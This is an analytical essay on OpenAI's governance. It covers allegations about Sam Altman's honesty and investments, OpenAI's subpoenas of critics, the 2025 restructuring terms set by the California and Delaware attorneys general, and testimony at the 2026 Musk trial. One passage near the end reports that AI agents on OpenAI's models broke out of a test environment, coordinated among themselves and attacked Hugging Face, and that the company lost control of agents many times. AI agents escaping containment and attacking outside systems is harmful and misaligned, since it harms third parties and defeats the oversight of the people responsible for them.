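The general complaint about Altman's honesty has perhaps four sources: Murati, Sutskever, the outside directors and the Amodeis. Three of the four were in contact with one another in the autumn of 2023. This is decent support for the claim that senior people had stopped trusting him, but much weaker support for any particular episode in the memo. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati repeated the claim about trust in her 2026 trial testimony.

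When Toner repeated her criticisms in May 2024, OpenAI responded by citing an independent review of Altman's dismissal. According to Fortune (2024), the review found that the board had not dismissed him over worries about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. That list does not include statements to the board itself, which were what Toner had complained about.

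### Altman's outside investments

"The OpenAI Files" says that Altman once claimed to have no personal financial interest in OpenAI, while much of his $1.6 billion fortune was in companies that work with it, such as Retro Biosciences and Rewind AI. Field also lists Helion Energy, Reddit, Stripe and Rain AI among the companies in Altman's portfolio whose business overlaps with OpenAI's. Some were OpenAI's partners or suppliers, and others may have discussed an acquisition.

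Each investment leaves its own record, so it hardly matters how many people noticed these holdings. The weak point is "much of", a proportion the summary states as fact. Most of the companies on the list are private, so outsiders can only estimate what a stake in them is worth, and the compilers were guessing at the portfolio as a whole. Filonov's article gives a Forbes estimate of $1.8 billion for Altman's fortune, made two days after the website appeared. The difference is small, but it shows that the total was also an estimate.

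The wording also conflates direct and indirect interests. Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, so a denial that he owned part of the company would have been accurate. But his stakes in its partners give him an indirect interest, which can still be large. If OpenAI signs a big contract with a start-up he partly owns, he can gain from the deal.

A later example involves Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman invested $375 million in 2021. He later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a deal that would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. The House Oversight Committee (2026) described the proposal in a letter to Altman on 8 May 2026 asking for OpenAI's records on conflicts of interest since 2015.

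In a letter from Congress, the footnotes for the Helion proposal lead to one Wall Street Journal article from April 2026. The committee was requesting evidence and had not yet gathered any of its own, so its letter is not an independent source for the newspaper's account, although the documents it requested could have provided one.

The OpenAI Files was more cautious about the directors. It called the board's conflicts "seemingly unaddressed" and said that OpenAI had announced no recusals, which leaves open the possibility that directors had recused themselves privately. This caution was justified. According to the Journal article, the board that took over after Altman's return set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts, including his, but OpenAI disclosed none of the details. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the committee had dealt with the conflicts.

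### The safety approval that Altman allegedly invented

To support its finding that Altman "repeatedly lied to board members", The OpenAI Files gives the example that he said OpenAI's legal team had approved an exemption from a safety process when it had not. The allegation closely resembles an episode in Sutskever's memo.

The memo's version concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. According to the memo, Altman misrepresented to Murati the opinion of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive and lawyer, about whether the model needed review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) before release. The section's title was "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Murati was an executive, not a director, so if The OpenAI Files is describing this episode, its example does not match its heading.

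It also has only one known source, since every screenshot in that section came from Murati. Screenshots are better evidence than memory, but she chose which ones to pass on. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and he realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review. He told OpenAI's lawyer that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". The OpenAI Files could not have taken this testimony into account in June 2025, because Sutskever gave it four months later.

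Better examples were available for the heading. Toner said publicly in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, which left the board unable to judge how well those processes worked. Hagey reported similar allegations. According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), directors found that Altman had misrepresented safety approvals for improvements to GPT-4 and had not told them about a Microsoft test in India. Toner was describing her own experience as a director, so her complaint did not depend on Murati.

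Even so, "inaccurate information" is weaker than "lied", because a chief executive can misinform a board through carelessness. Whether Altman lied depends on what he knew at the time. Toner did use the word "lying", but about Altman's alleged attempt to turn other directors against her after she published a paper that criticised OpenAI. The second example in The OpenAI Files, that Altman had falsely reported that one director wanted another removed, fits the heading better because it concerns what he told the board.

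Sutskever testified that he had found Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported removing her. Altman was not the only director who wanted her removed, but this does not settle whether he lied about what a colleague had said.

### The charge that Musk was behind the critics

The groups had good reason to publish a statement about their funding. In May 2025 Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of California nonprofits, complained that OpenAI was emailing the coalition's members and implying that they were working with Musk for commercial reasons. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* includes his complaint.

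OpenAI then looked for such ties through subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony that a party to a lawsuit can send to people outside it. One reached Johnston's home on 19 August 2025, two months after the website appeared. It was part of the Musk case, in which the Midas Project had no role. According to Particle News, at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas. Six of them had not taken part in the case, and the seventh, Encode, had filed an amicus brief.

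The subpoenas sought information about donors and all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Futurism, Johnston said OpenAI also wanted to know about "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them", as well as congressional offices and potential investors. In *OpenAI #15*, Zvi quotes a report that OpenAI asked Encode for any documents on Musk's involvement in its founding.

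Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in public. According to The Decoder, he said Encode had sided with Musk early on, that OpenAI wanted to preserve evidence and find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that OpenAI was not suing Encode. He also asked who was paying for the campaigns of groups that had only recently begun criticising OpenAI.

Some of this was reasonable, because Musk was suing OpenAI, competing with it and trying to buy it, and a secret campaign financed by him could have been relevant to OpenAI's counterclaims. Encode had also entered the case voluntarily. But OpenAI could have answered most of the question about money by asking for the donors' names, and it is hard to see why it also needed to know which former employees had talked to a watchdog. An employee who had spoken to Johnston in confidence could reasonably have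 feared exposure.

Johnston said the Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken money from him, and would have told OpenAI so if asked. He said he had criticised Musk's management of xAI so harshly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, another recipient, also denied taking money from Musk.

One of OpenAI's leads was mistaken. OpenAI suspected that the chair of CANI, a critical group, was connected to Musk, who runs Tesla, because the chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that they had named the LLC after their street, which used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder.

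Concern about critics' money later extended to the press. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* described how an organisation called Tarbell placed early-career reporters on fellowships at outlets including NBC News, Bloomberg and the parent company of The Verge. OpenAI had complained about an NBC article from October 2025, the month NBC reported on the subpoenas. People familiar with the arrangement told Semafor that the newsrooms' editors, not Tarbell, supervised the fellows. Funding of this kind is a more plausible shared influence than secret payments from Musk, since it could affect which stories get written even if nobody interferes with the reporting.

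Even if Musk had paid for the website, the exit agreements published by Vox would contain the same clauses, and OpenAI's 2019 promise would read the same. His money would matter more where the compilers used their own judgement, such as when estimating Altman's portfolio, choosing headings and deciding which favourable evidence to leave out. Readers would have good reason to distrust those parts, but they should check them anyway because campaigners compiled them.

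OpenAI does not appear to have published any evidence that Musk or a competitor financed the Midas Project. Johnston said that after the subpoena, insurers refused to cover his organisation because of the news coverage, and he suggested that making a group uninsurable was one way to limit what it could say. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the company's tactics. OpenAI had completed its restructuring by the end of October 2025, little more than two months after the process server's visit.

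## How OpenAI and the attorneys general responded

### The reversal of 5 May 2025

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the first letter to the attorneys general became public, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The company would still turn the subsidiary into a PBC with ordinary shares and remove the caps on investors' returns. Altman told staff that in 2015 the founders had not known how anyone would build or use AGI. That is a reason to revise an old structure, but it does not explain why the nonprofit should stay in charge of the new one. On that point, Frazier quotes the company as saying that the board had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general.

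The attorneys general claimed more of the credit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), Bonta described a long investigation of both the first plan and the revised one, with extensive negotiations. Jennings's announcement does not credit former employees. OpenAI's "civic leaders" were probably not former employees either, because ten days later the company's lawyers used the phrase for the heads of California nonprofits.

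Officials have an incentive to claim credit, but their account is consistent with the order of events. Jennings had opened her review six months before the first letter, and she could sue, while the signatories could only ask her to. OpenAI was also under pressure from the court, where Judge Gonzalez Rogers had allowed Musk's claim of breach of charitable trust to proceed on 1 May, four days before the announcement. Because so much happened within a few weeks, the timing alone cannot show what led to the company's decision.

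The attorneys general were probably the direct cause of the reversal. Critics, including the former employees, may have helped by giving them good arguments, though no published evidence shows this. The October terms contain a narrower version of the primary duty that Hedley and his co-signatories proposed on 12 May. But Jennings named the mission's priority first among three concerns she had held since her review began, and her outside lawyers could have thought of the same remedy.

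The concession seems to have done little harm to OpenAI's standing with investors. SoftBank's finance chief told analysts that from his company's point of view "nothing has really changed". Obsolete took this as a sign that the new plan was close to the old one. His remark would also make sense if investors had mainly wanted the caps removed, as SoftBank's published conditions suggest. He spoke before the attorneys general had added their terms.

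### Why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares

On 15 May OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which is the company's fullest defence of its plan. They were answering a 9 April petition from a coalition of California nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, not the letter that the ten former employees had signed. Much of the reply applies to both because the two groups made overlapping complaints.

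The lawyers began with the Charter, which the former employees had also relied on. According to one passage, OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society. Staying there had become extremely expensive. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Google, Meta and Musk's xAI were not controlled by charities, and by 2025 Google was planning to spend $75 billion on AI in a year, Meta was planning to spend as much as $65 billion, and xAI had raised more than $12 billion.

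OpenAI could not offer investors or employees "traditional and easy-to-understand equity". According to the lawyers, many potential investors had turned down its recent funding rounds for this reason. If OpenAI could not keep up, a few companies and individuals with no duty to the public might control AGI.

This is a serious argument. A nonprofit that fully controls a laboratory protects nobody if the laboratory has fallen far behind, because other companies will decide how to build the most powerful systems. The critics reply that OpenAI's purpose is to make AGI go well, not necessarily to build it, but this does not fully answer the argument. Being at the frontier lets an organisation set an example, test dangerous models early and bargain with governments, which it mostly could not do after falling far behind.

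But the argument supports issuing ordinary shares, not ending nonprofit control. OpenAI had presented the two as one package in December 2024, but by May it was telling Bonta that it could have ordinary shares and keep nonprofit control. The former employees and their co-signatories had made the same point in April.

Outsiders also cannot check how many investors the structure had put off, because the letter names none. Obsolete cited an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had wanted more of the October 2024 round than OpenAI was selling, and at first called this a direct contradiction. A reader objected that a round can have more demand than it can fill even if some investors stay away, and the reporter conceded that "direct contradiction" was too strong.

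### What the nonprofit would gain

The lawyers promised that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. The nonprofit would swap its claim on profits for a large block of shares, which would give it money to spend sooner, and it could use the PBC's technology and staff. OpenAI expected that these terms could make the nonprofit the best-resourced charity in history.

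They also denied that OpenAI had ever diverted charitable assets. The nonprofit had moved assets into the subsidiary in 2019 in return for a stake judged fair in an independent valuation, and it still held that stake. They cited Mozilla, whose charitable foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser, as a precedent. The comparison is fair for OpenAI's May plan, under which the nonprofit would pursue its purpose through a business it controlled, but not for its December plan.

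The lawyers conceded in the letter that a PBC's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as Hedley and his co-signatories had said. But they maintained that the PBC would operate under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today", although the existing operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit.

Obsolete pointed out another weakness in the lawyers' response. They denied the coalition's claim that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. But the coalition made that claim on 9 April, when the December plan was still in force, and it accurately described that plan.

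### How OpenAI described its critics and former employees

In their reply to the coalition of California charities, the lawyers thanked it for its "critical work" but mentioned Musk nearly twenty times. They wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors, many of whom stood to "massively profit" if it faltered, had "sponsored a false narrative", and that the coalition's legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Similar positions don't show that a competitor funded the coalition, and the letter offers no evidence that Musk had anything to do with the petition.

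OpenAI's lawyers, by contrast, quoted the twelve former employees' amicus brief with approval, two weeks after Judge Gonzalez Rogers had refused to consider it. They wrote that the twelve had "noted" that nonprofit control of the business was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent" and a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the mission. They used these passages to argue that the 2019 restructuring had been good for the charity.

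This is the strongest support the brief received. OpenAI had good reason to dispute its critics' recollections of recruiting, but its lawyers repeated them to a regulator as fact. They did not confirm what Altman had told staff at the meeting in late 2020, which they had no need to mention. The quotation also seems to conflict with their complaint that the same structure made it harder to compete for staff. Both could be true if nonprofit control attracted researchers worried about safety in 2020, while the lack of ordinary shares put off engineers with higher offers in 2025.

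The lawyers and former staff disagreed most sharply about November 2023, when nearly all employees backed Altman after his dismissal. The coalition had attributed that support to the employees' financial stakes, and the lawyers answered that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". A former employee who had signed the staff letter for Altman told Obsolete that the lawyers' answer was "a blatant lie". The person said that OpenAI had been about to let employees sell shares, that people had millions of dollars at stake, and that employees had discussed on Slack how the dismissal would affect the sale.

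One anonymous witness is enough to refute "zero support", particularly one who admits having had millions at stake. But the account does not show that money was the only motive. The same person said that many colleagues did not trust Altman but believed the company would collapse if they did not sign. Slack messages from those days could show how common each concern was.

The former employee also dismissed OpenAI's assurance that its board had become stronger since 2023, calling the board "packed with a supermajority of Sam loyalists". That opinion about people's loyalties is much harder to check than the share sale. Hedley told Frazier that the May announcement had "little impact" on his concerns about OpenAI's legal duties.

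### The terms of October 2025

Neither attorney general formally approved the restructuring, but each agreed not to object to it, subject to conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains Bonta's conditions. It is a contract that OpenAI signed and that a San Francisco court can enforce. Jennings announced a very similar list the next day. The main terms cover five subjects.

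**The PBC's board.** The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that shareholders can too, by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit's 26% of the ordinary shares counts in such a vote, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to back a removal that it opposed. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

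On safety and security decisions, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to write this rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Delaware's ordinary balancing rule applies to all other decisions.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. A separate contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

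Within a year, at least one more director had to serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The other directors could serve on both if they took annual training on the different duties they owed to each.

The nonprofit must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a reduction in its own rights. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study the proposal. The notice gives him time to go to court but does not let him veto the proposal. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and its executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

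Two gaps could matter a great deal. The first is that the memorandum does not stop the nonprofit's board from giving up the Class N shares, and the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds them. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control, so Bonta would have three weeks to respond. The second is that nobody has published a definition of "safety and security issues". The term clearly covers halting a dangerous model, but it is unclear whether it covers deciding how much computing power safety researchers get, which was Leike's complaint in 2024.

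### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit got 26% of the PBC's ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. Those figures imply a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The nonprofit also got a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or to around $5 trillion for the whole company. In January 2025 the press had reported a stake of about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% depending on the valuation.

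Whether 26% was a fair exchange depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Under the old structure, the nonprofit held roughly 2% of the equity and a right to everything above the caps. If the caps hypothetically totaled $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out exactly that much, the nonprofit would have received about $20 billion under the old terms and would receive $260 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have received at least $2 trillion under the old terms and would receive $780 billion, plus whatever the warrant adds, under the new ones. Leaving aside the warrant and the 2%, the old terms are better for the nonprofit once total payouts exceed the caps by about 35%.

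So the nonprofit would receive far more money if OpenAI was an ordinary success, but it gave up most of its share of an extraordinary one, which was the case OpenAI's founders had designed the caps for. Bonta accepted the exchange partly on the basis that it was "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because the total of the caps and the terms of the warrant are not public. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that a warrant with a deadline would reward the nonprofit for speed, including when its safety committee was deciding whether to delay a model.

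Investors and employees together own about 74% of OpenAI's ordinary shares, but they cannot appoint any directors. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI as having ceded almost three-quarters of nonprofit control to these groups, though that fraction refers to equity rather than control.

### What became of the six safeguards

The letters of April and May had forecast what would happen to six safeguards. The final column shows what the October terms did to each:

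| Safeguard | April forecast | May forecast | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | No | No by default | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that attorneys general can enforce | No | No by default | Partly: they can enforce the nonprofit directors' duties and the October terms |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Rumored no | No | No: ordinary shares, with 26% and a warrant for the nonprofit |
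| Most directors are independent | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, but the PBC's board judges who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No by default | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with and assist a safety-conscious project | Unknown | Unknown | The PBC adopts the Charter, but its certificate does not include the promise |

Of the four losses the April letter predicted, the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI are gone, while the mission's priority and the duty that attorneys general can enforce survive in part. According to Not For Private Gain, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI and no longer do, although Fortune (2025) reported that its access to confidential research methods ends when AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first. The May letter also warned that the nonprofit would stop being the company's manager and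 become a shareholder with power over appointments, which is what happened except on safety and security.

The two partial survivals do not mean the signatories were wrong. They forecast what the December plan would do, and then what the May plan would do if OpenAI added no special terms. The attorneys general insisted on special terms, so neither version took effect and the forecasts cannot be tested. Readers can still check the legal reasoning behind them, and OpenAI's own lawyers confirmed its central point in their letter to Bonta.

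Not For Private Gain drew up its own comparison in November 2025 and was a little generous to the attorneys general. Under the December plan, it listed the promise to assist a competitor as "no by default" and the independent board as "no requirement", though it had marked both "unknown" in April. The later labels are defensible as descriptions of Delaware law, but they make the attorneys general appear to have saved more than the April labels would. The comparison also marked the promise "yes" for October, although its text explained that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate.

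The twelve former employees' forecast about that promise remains untested, although the nonprofit kept more power than they had feared.

### The first year in practice

The day after the deal, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the nonprofit's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. Kolter provided a less dramatic counterexample in May 2026, when he testified that his committee had twice formally requested that OpenAI delay a model and that its questions had delayed others. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The committee had existed since 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the October 2025 terms.

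In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

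Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. The caution is right, because the rule limits what directors may consider, and a bad outcome does not show what anyone considered. Engineers can make a poor decision without thinking about shareholders, and the question may never have reached the board. Minutes and internal messages could show whether it did, and whether commercial deadlines played a part. The rule is the most valuable term the attorneys general secured, but without those records it is also one of the hardest to check from outside.

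The committee may also lack the time and staff to do its job. Its members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to help them oversee the PBC. OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report, though the first year was not quite over.

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, meeting the deadline for that appointment. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, called this the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. It also described a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the October deal. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. The PBC's board decides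 which of its own members are independent, so the October terms do not guarantee that an outsider will review such ties.

The same review made a weaker charge, that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission during the restructuring. Fortune reported that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 left out the word "safely", which every earlier filing had included. But the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and a summary on a tax form does not amend a certificate. The omission may reflect the company's priorities, but it did not change anyone's legal duties.

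The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has been slow to start its charitable work. It hired its first full-time staff in March 2026. OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, toward a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. By September the Foundation's shares were worth close to $200 billion, so the planned minimum was about 0.5% of their value. A private foundation of that size would have to pay out 5%, or $10 billion, each year.

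A stock market listing could weaken the nonprofit's control. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, according to AP (2026). The nonprofit's power to appoint directors comes with the Class N shares, so selling ordinary shares to the public would not in itself end that power. But new investors might press the board to give up the Class N shares, and OpenAI has not yet publicly confirmed that the nonprofit's rights will survive a listing.

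Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and demanded documents in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he announced a lawsuit against both the PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that was supposed to supervise the company. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported his allegation that OpenAI had obstructed the investigation.

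The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, and not its charity law. Bonta could have brought such a case without the October terms. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he is right, the regular meetings OpenAI agreed to in 2025 did not give his office the information it needed.

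To show that the danger is urgent, Bonta's lawyers also quote in the complaint a joint warning by current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Former employees had written to his office a year earlier, in 2025, asking it to act.

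## What sworn testimony added at the 2026 trial

Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve former employees whose brief Judge Gonzalez Rogers had refused, testified before a jury in Oakland on 7 May 2026, in the second week of the trial of Musk's suit. She spoke under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could question her. The open letters and The OpenAI Files had not allowed for any questioning.

The trial could test only part of what former employees had said. The jury considered whether Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped with the breach. Musk's lawyers wanted Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had signed the April 2025 letter, to discuss the risk of a catastrophe. The judge refused, saying the trial was about charitable trust, not AI safety, according to Local News Matters. She also gave each side a fixed number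 of hours. Lawyers had little reason to spend that time on a claim that would not help their own side, so the lack of a challenge to a statement at trial is weak evidence that it was true.

### Rosie Campbell's evidence

Musk's lawyers called Campbell, who had worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, as a witness. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity had attracted her, and that she saw the company turn from research towards commercial products while she was there. Her team, AGI Readiness, studied the risks of AGI and was particularly worried that a few companies would hold too much of the world's AI capability. OpenAI closed both her team and the Superalignment team.

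Two independent directors resigned after Altman's return in November 2023, and she was also concerned that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Outsiders can partly check this against the directors' careers. Her criticism fits the board of late 2023 better than the present one, since OpenAI later put Zico Kolter in charge of its safety committee and, after the trial, appointed Paul Christiano.

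OpenAI let members of the two teams look for other jobs inside the company, but Campbell saw none that would allow her to continue her work. She testified that about half of her team left OpenAI, according to SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider report.

Press accounts of Campbell's testimony disagree on some details. The Mendocino Voice reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. That date cannot be right for Superalignment, which OpenAI had disbanded by late May that year, five months before Miles Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness. SarkariForms gives no dates for the closures. Either Campbell or the reporter may have confused the two closures. The error makes her case look slightly weaker than it was, because two closures months apart are better evidence of a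 trend than a single reorganisation.

The accounts also differ on why she left. SarkariForms reports that she quit because she believed OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to safety. The Mendocino Voice reports only that she could not find the work she wanted to do, which is closer to her farewell message to colleagues. Both reasons could have played a part.

### What had changed since her farewell message

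Campbell was more specific in court than she had been when she left:

| Subject | Farewell message, 2024 | Testimony, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The changes that had unsettled her | Not described | A turn from research to products, and new directors with less safety experience |
| The end of her team | She saw no place left for her kind of work | About half the team left the company |
| Whether OpenAI's approach was good enough | It might not be enough for much more powerful systems | The mission would be difficult to achieve without the work her team did |
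| Other companies | No comparison | xAI's approach to safety was probably worse |

Campbell's figure for her team is the most useful addition, because her former colleagues could confirm or deny it. Brundage had written that the team's members would move to other parts of OpenAI. If Campbell is right, the move succeeded for only about half of them. Some of the others may have left for reasons like Brundage's, mostly independence and freedom to publish.

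Her statement about the mission is more of a judgement. Closing a team does not necessarily end its work, but her concern is more plausible because OpenAI later also disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which was due to take over some of the projects. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know what happened to the individual projects.

The testimony supported the joint brief less. Campbell joined in 2021, so she could not confirm what Altman had told staff in late 2020. She testified that the mission had attracted her. That is not quite what the brief claimed about recruiting, since a person can join a company for its mission without caring who appoints its board. She does not discuss nonprofit control in either press account.

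Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, came closer to the brief's argument in a recorded deposition that the jury saw the same day. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined, because it seemed able to resist pressure from investors. But it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and she testified that the board came to doubt what Altman was telling it. Her testimony supports both the twelve former employees' view that the structure had a purpose and Todor Markov's doubts about whether it restrained anyone in practice.

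### Where her evidence helped OpenAI

OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous amounts of computing power, like that OpenAI had obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial AI products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Whether OpenAI needed a for-profit structure to raise enough money was central to its defence. Altman testified that it was the only way to fund the development of safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI also played parts of the depositions of two of Altman's critics, McCauley and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI used them to show that the company's leaders had thought massive outside investment was necessary.

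In her answer, Campbell distinguished building AGI from making sure that it benefits everyone, as did the April letter, which she had not signed. This is a fair reading of OpenAI's charitable purpose, but the two are hard to keep apart in her own field. Her kind of work included testing models for dangerous capabilities, and somebody has to pay to train a powerful model before anyone can test it. A nonprofit could test other companies' models instead, if they let it. Her "not necessarily" is therefore defensible, but it leaves open how much influence a nonprofit would have without the computing power to train such models.

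Campbell also said that xAI, Musk's own company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This is consistent with her criticism of OpenAI, which could have become less careful and still be more careful than a competitor. The remark makes it harder to dismiss her as Musk's ally, since she was testifying for his side. But she was presumably judging xAI from the outside, so her opinion is better evidence of her independence than of how xAI operates.

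She had also signed the staff letter of November 2023 that demanded Altman's return. She told the jury she had feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her account supports what the anonymous former employee told Obsolete, that staff signed out of fear of a collapse and not only for money. She could speak only for herself, but the letter is poor evidence that everyone who signed it trusted Altman.

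### Murati in her own words

Until the trial, most of what the public knew about Murati's view of Altman came from other people. The OpenAI Files quoted a remark of hers that a journalist had reported, and Ilya Sutskever's memo to the board relied on screenshots she had given him. On 6 May the jury watched her recorded testimony. She was concerned that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

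A lawyer asked OpenAI's former chief technology officer whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest with her. After a long pause, she answered "not always", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She also agreed that he had undermined her in that role and had pitted other executives against one another.

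The second-hand accounts had therefore been right about Murati's main complaint. Her testimony makes it unlikely that Sutskever misunderstood or exaggerated the general picture. But she was the source of both the memo and the testimony, so we can be more confident about what she thought, but we don't have another witness to what Altman did. She also has an interest of her own, since she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up.

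Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. The OpenAI Files had left this out. She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". A reader who saw only the earlier quotation, about her reported discomfort with Altman leading the company to AGI, would probably have guessed that she wanted him gone. But she could have distrusted him and still expected his sudden removal to do more harm.

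Murati's reason for supporting Altman's return was nearly the same as Campbell's. Both women had criticised him since, which gave them some incentive to describe their earlier support as reluctant. But Murati's efforts to get fuller reasons from the board fit her account, and other people involved could contradict it if it were false.

### The safety approval, at first hand

Murati also testified about the safety approval that Altman allegedly invented. She said he had told her that OpenAI's legal department did not think a new model needed review by the Deployment Safety Board before release. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

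Mira Murati testified that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then head of the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". The New Yorker had earlier identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to diyhaven858's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which relied on The Verge's description of the deposition.

Murati's testimony improves on Sutskever's second-hand memo because she had spoken to both Altman and Kwon and could describe each conversation from memory. Her evidence is first-hand about what each man told her, but only Kwon could confirm what he had actually advised Altman.

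There is still some doubt about whether Altman's false statement was a lie. He could have misunderstood Kwon or heard what he wanted to hear, and Murati called the difference between the two men a "misalignment", which is milder than the memo's heading, "Lying to Mira". The case for a lie is stronger if Altman often misreported what others said, and Helen Toner, another of the directors who dismissed him, testified that he did. She said the board worried he was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get his way, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

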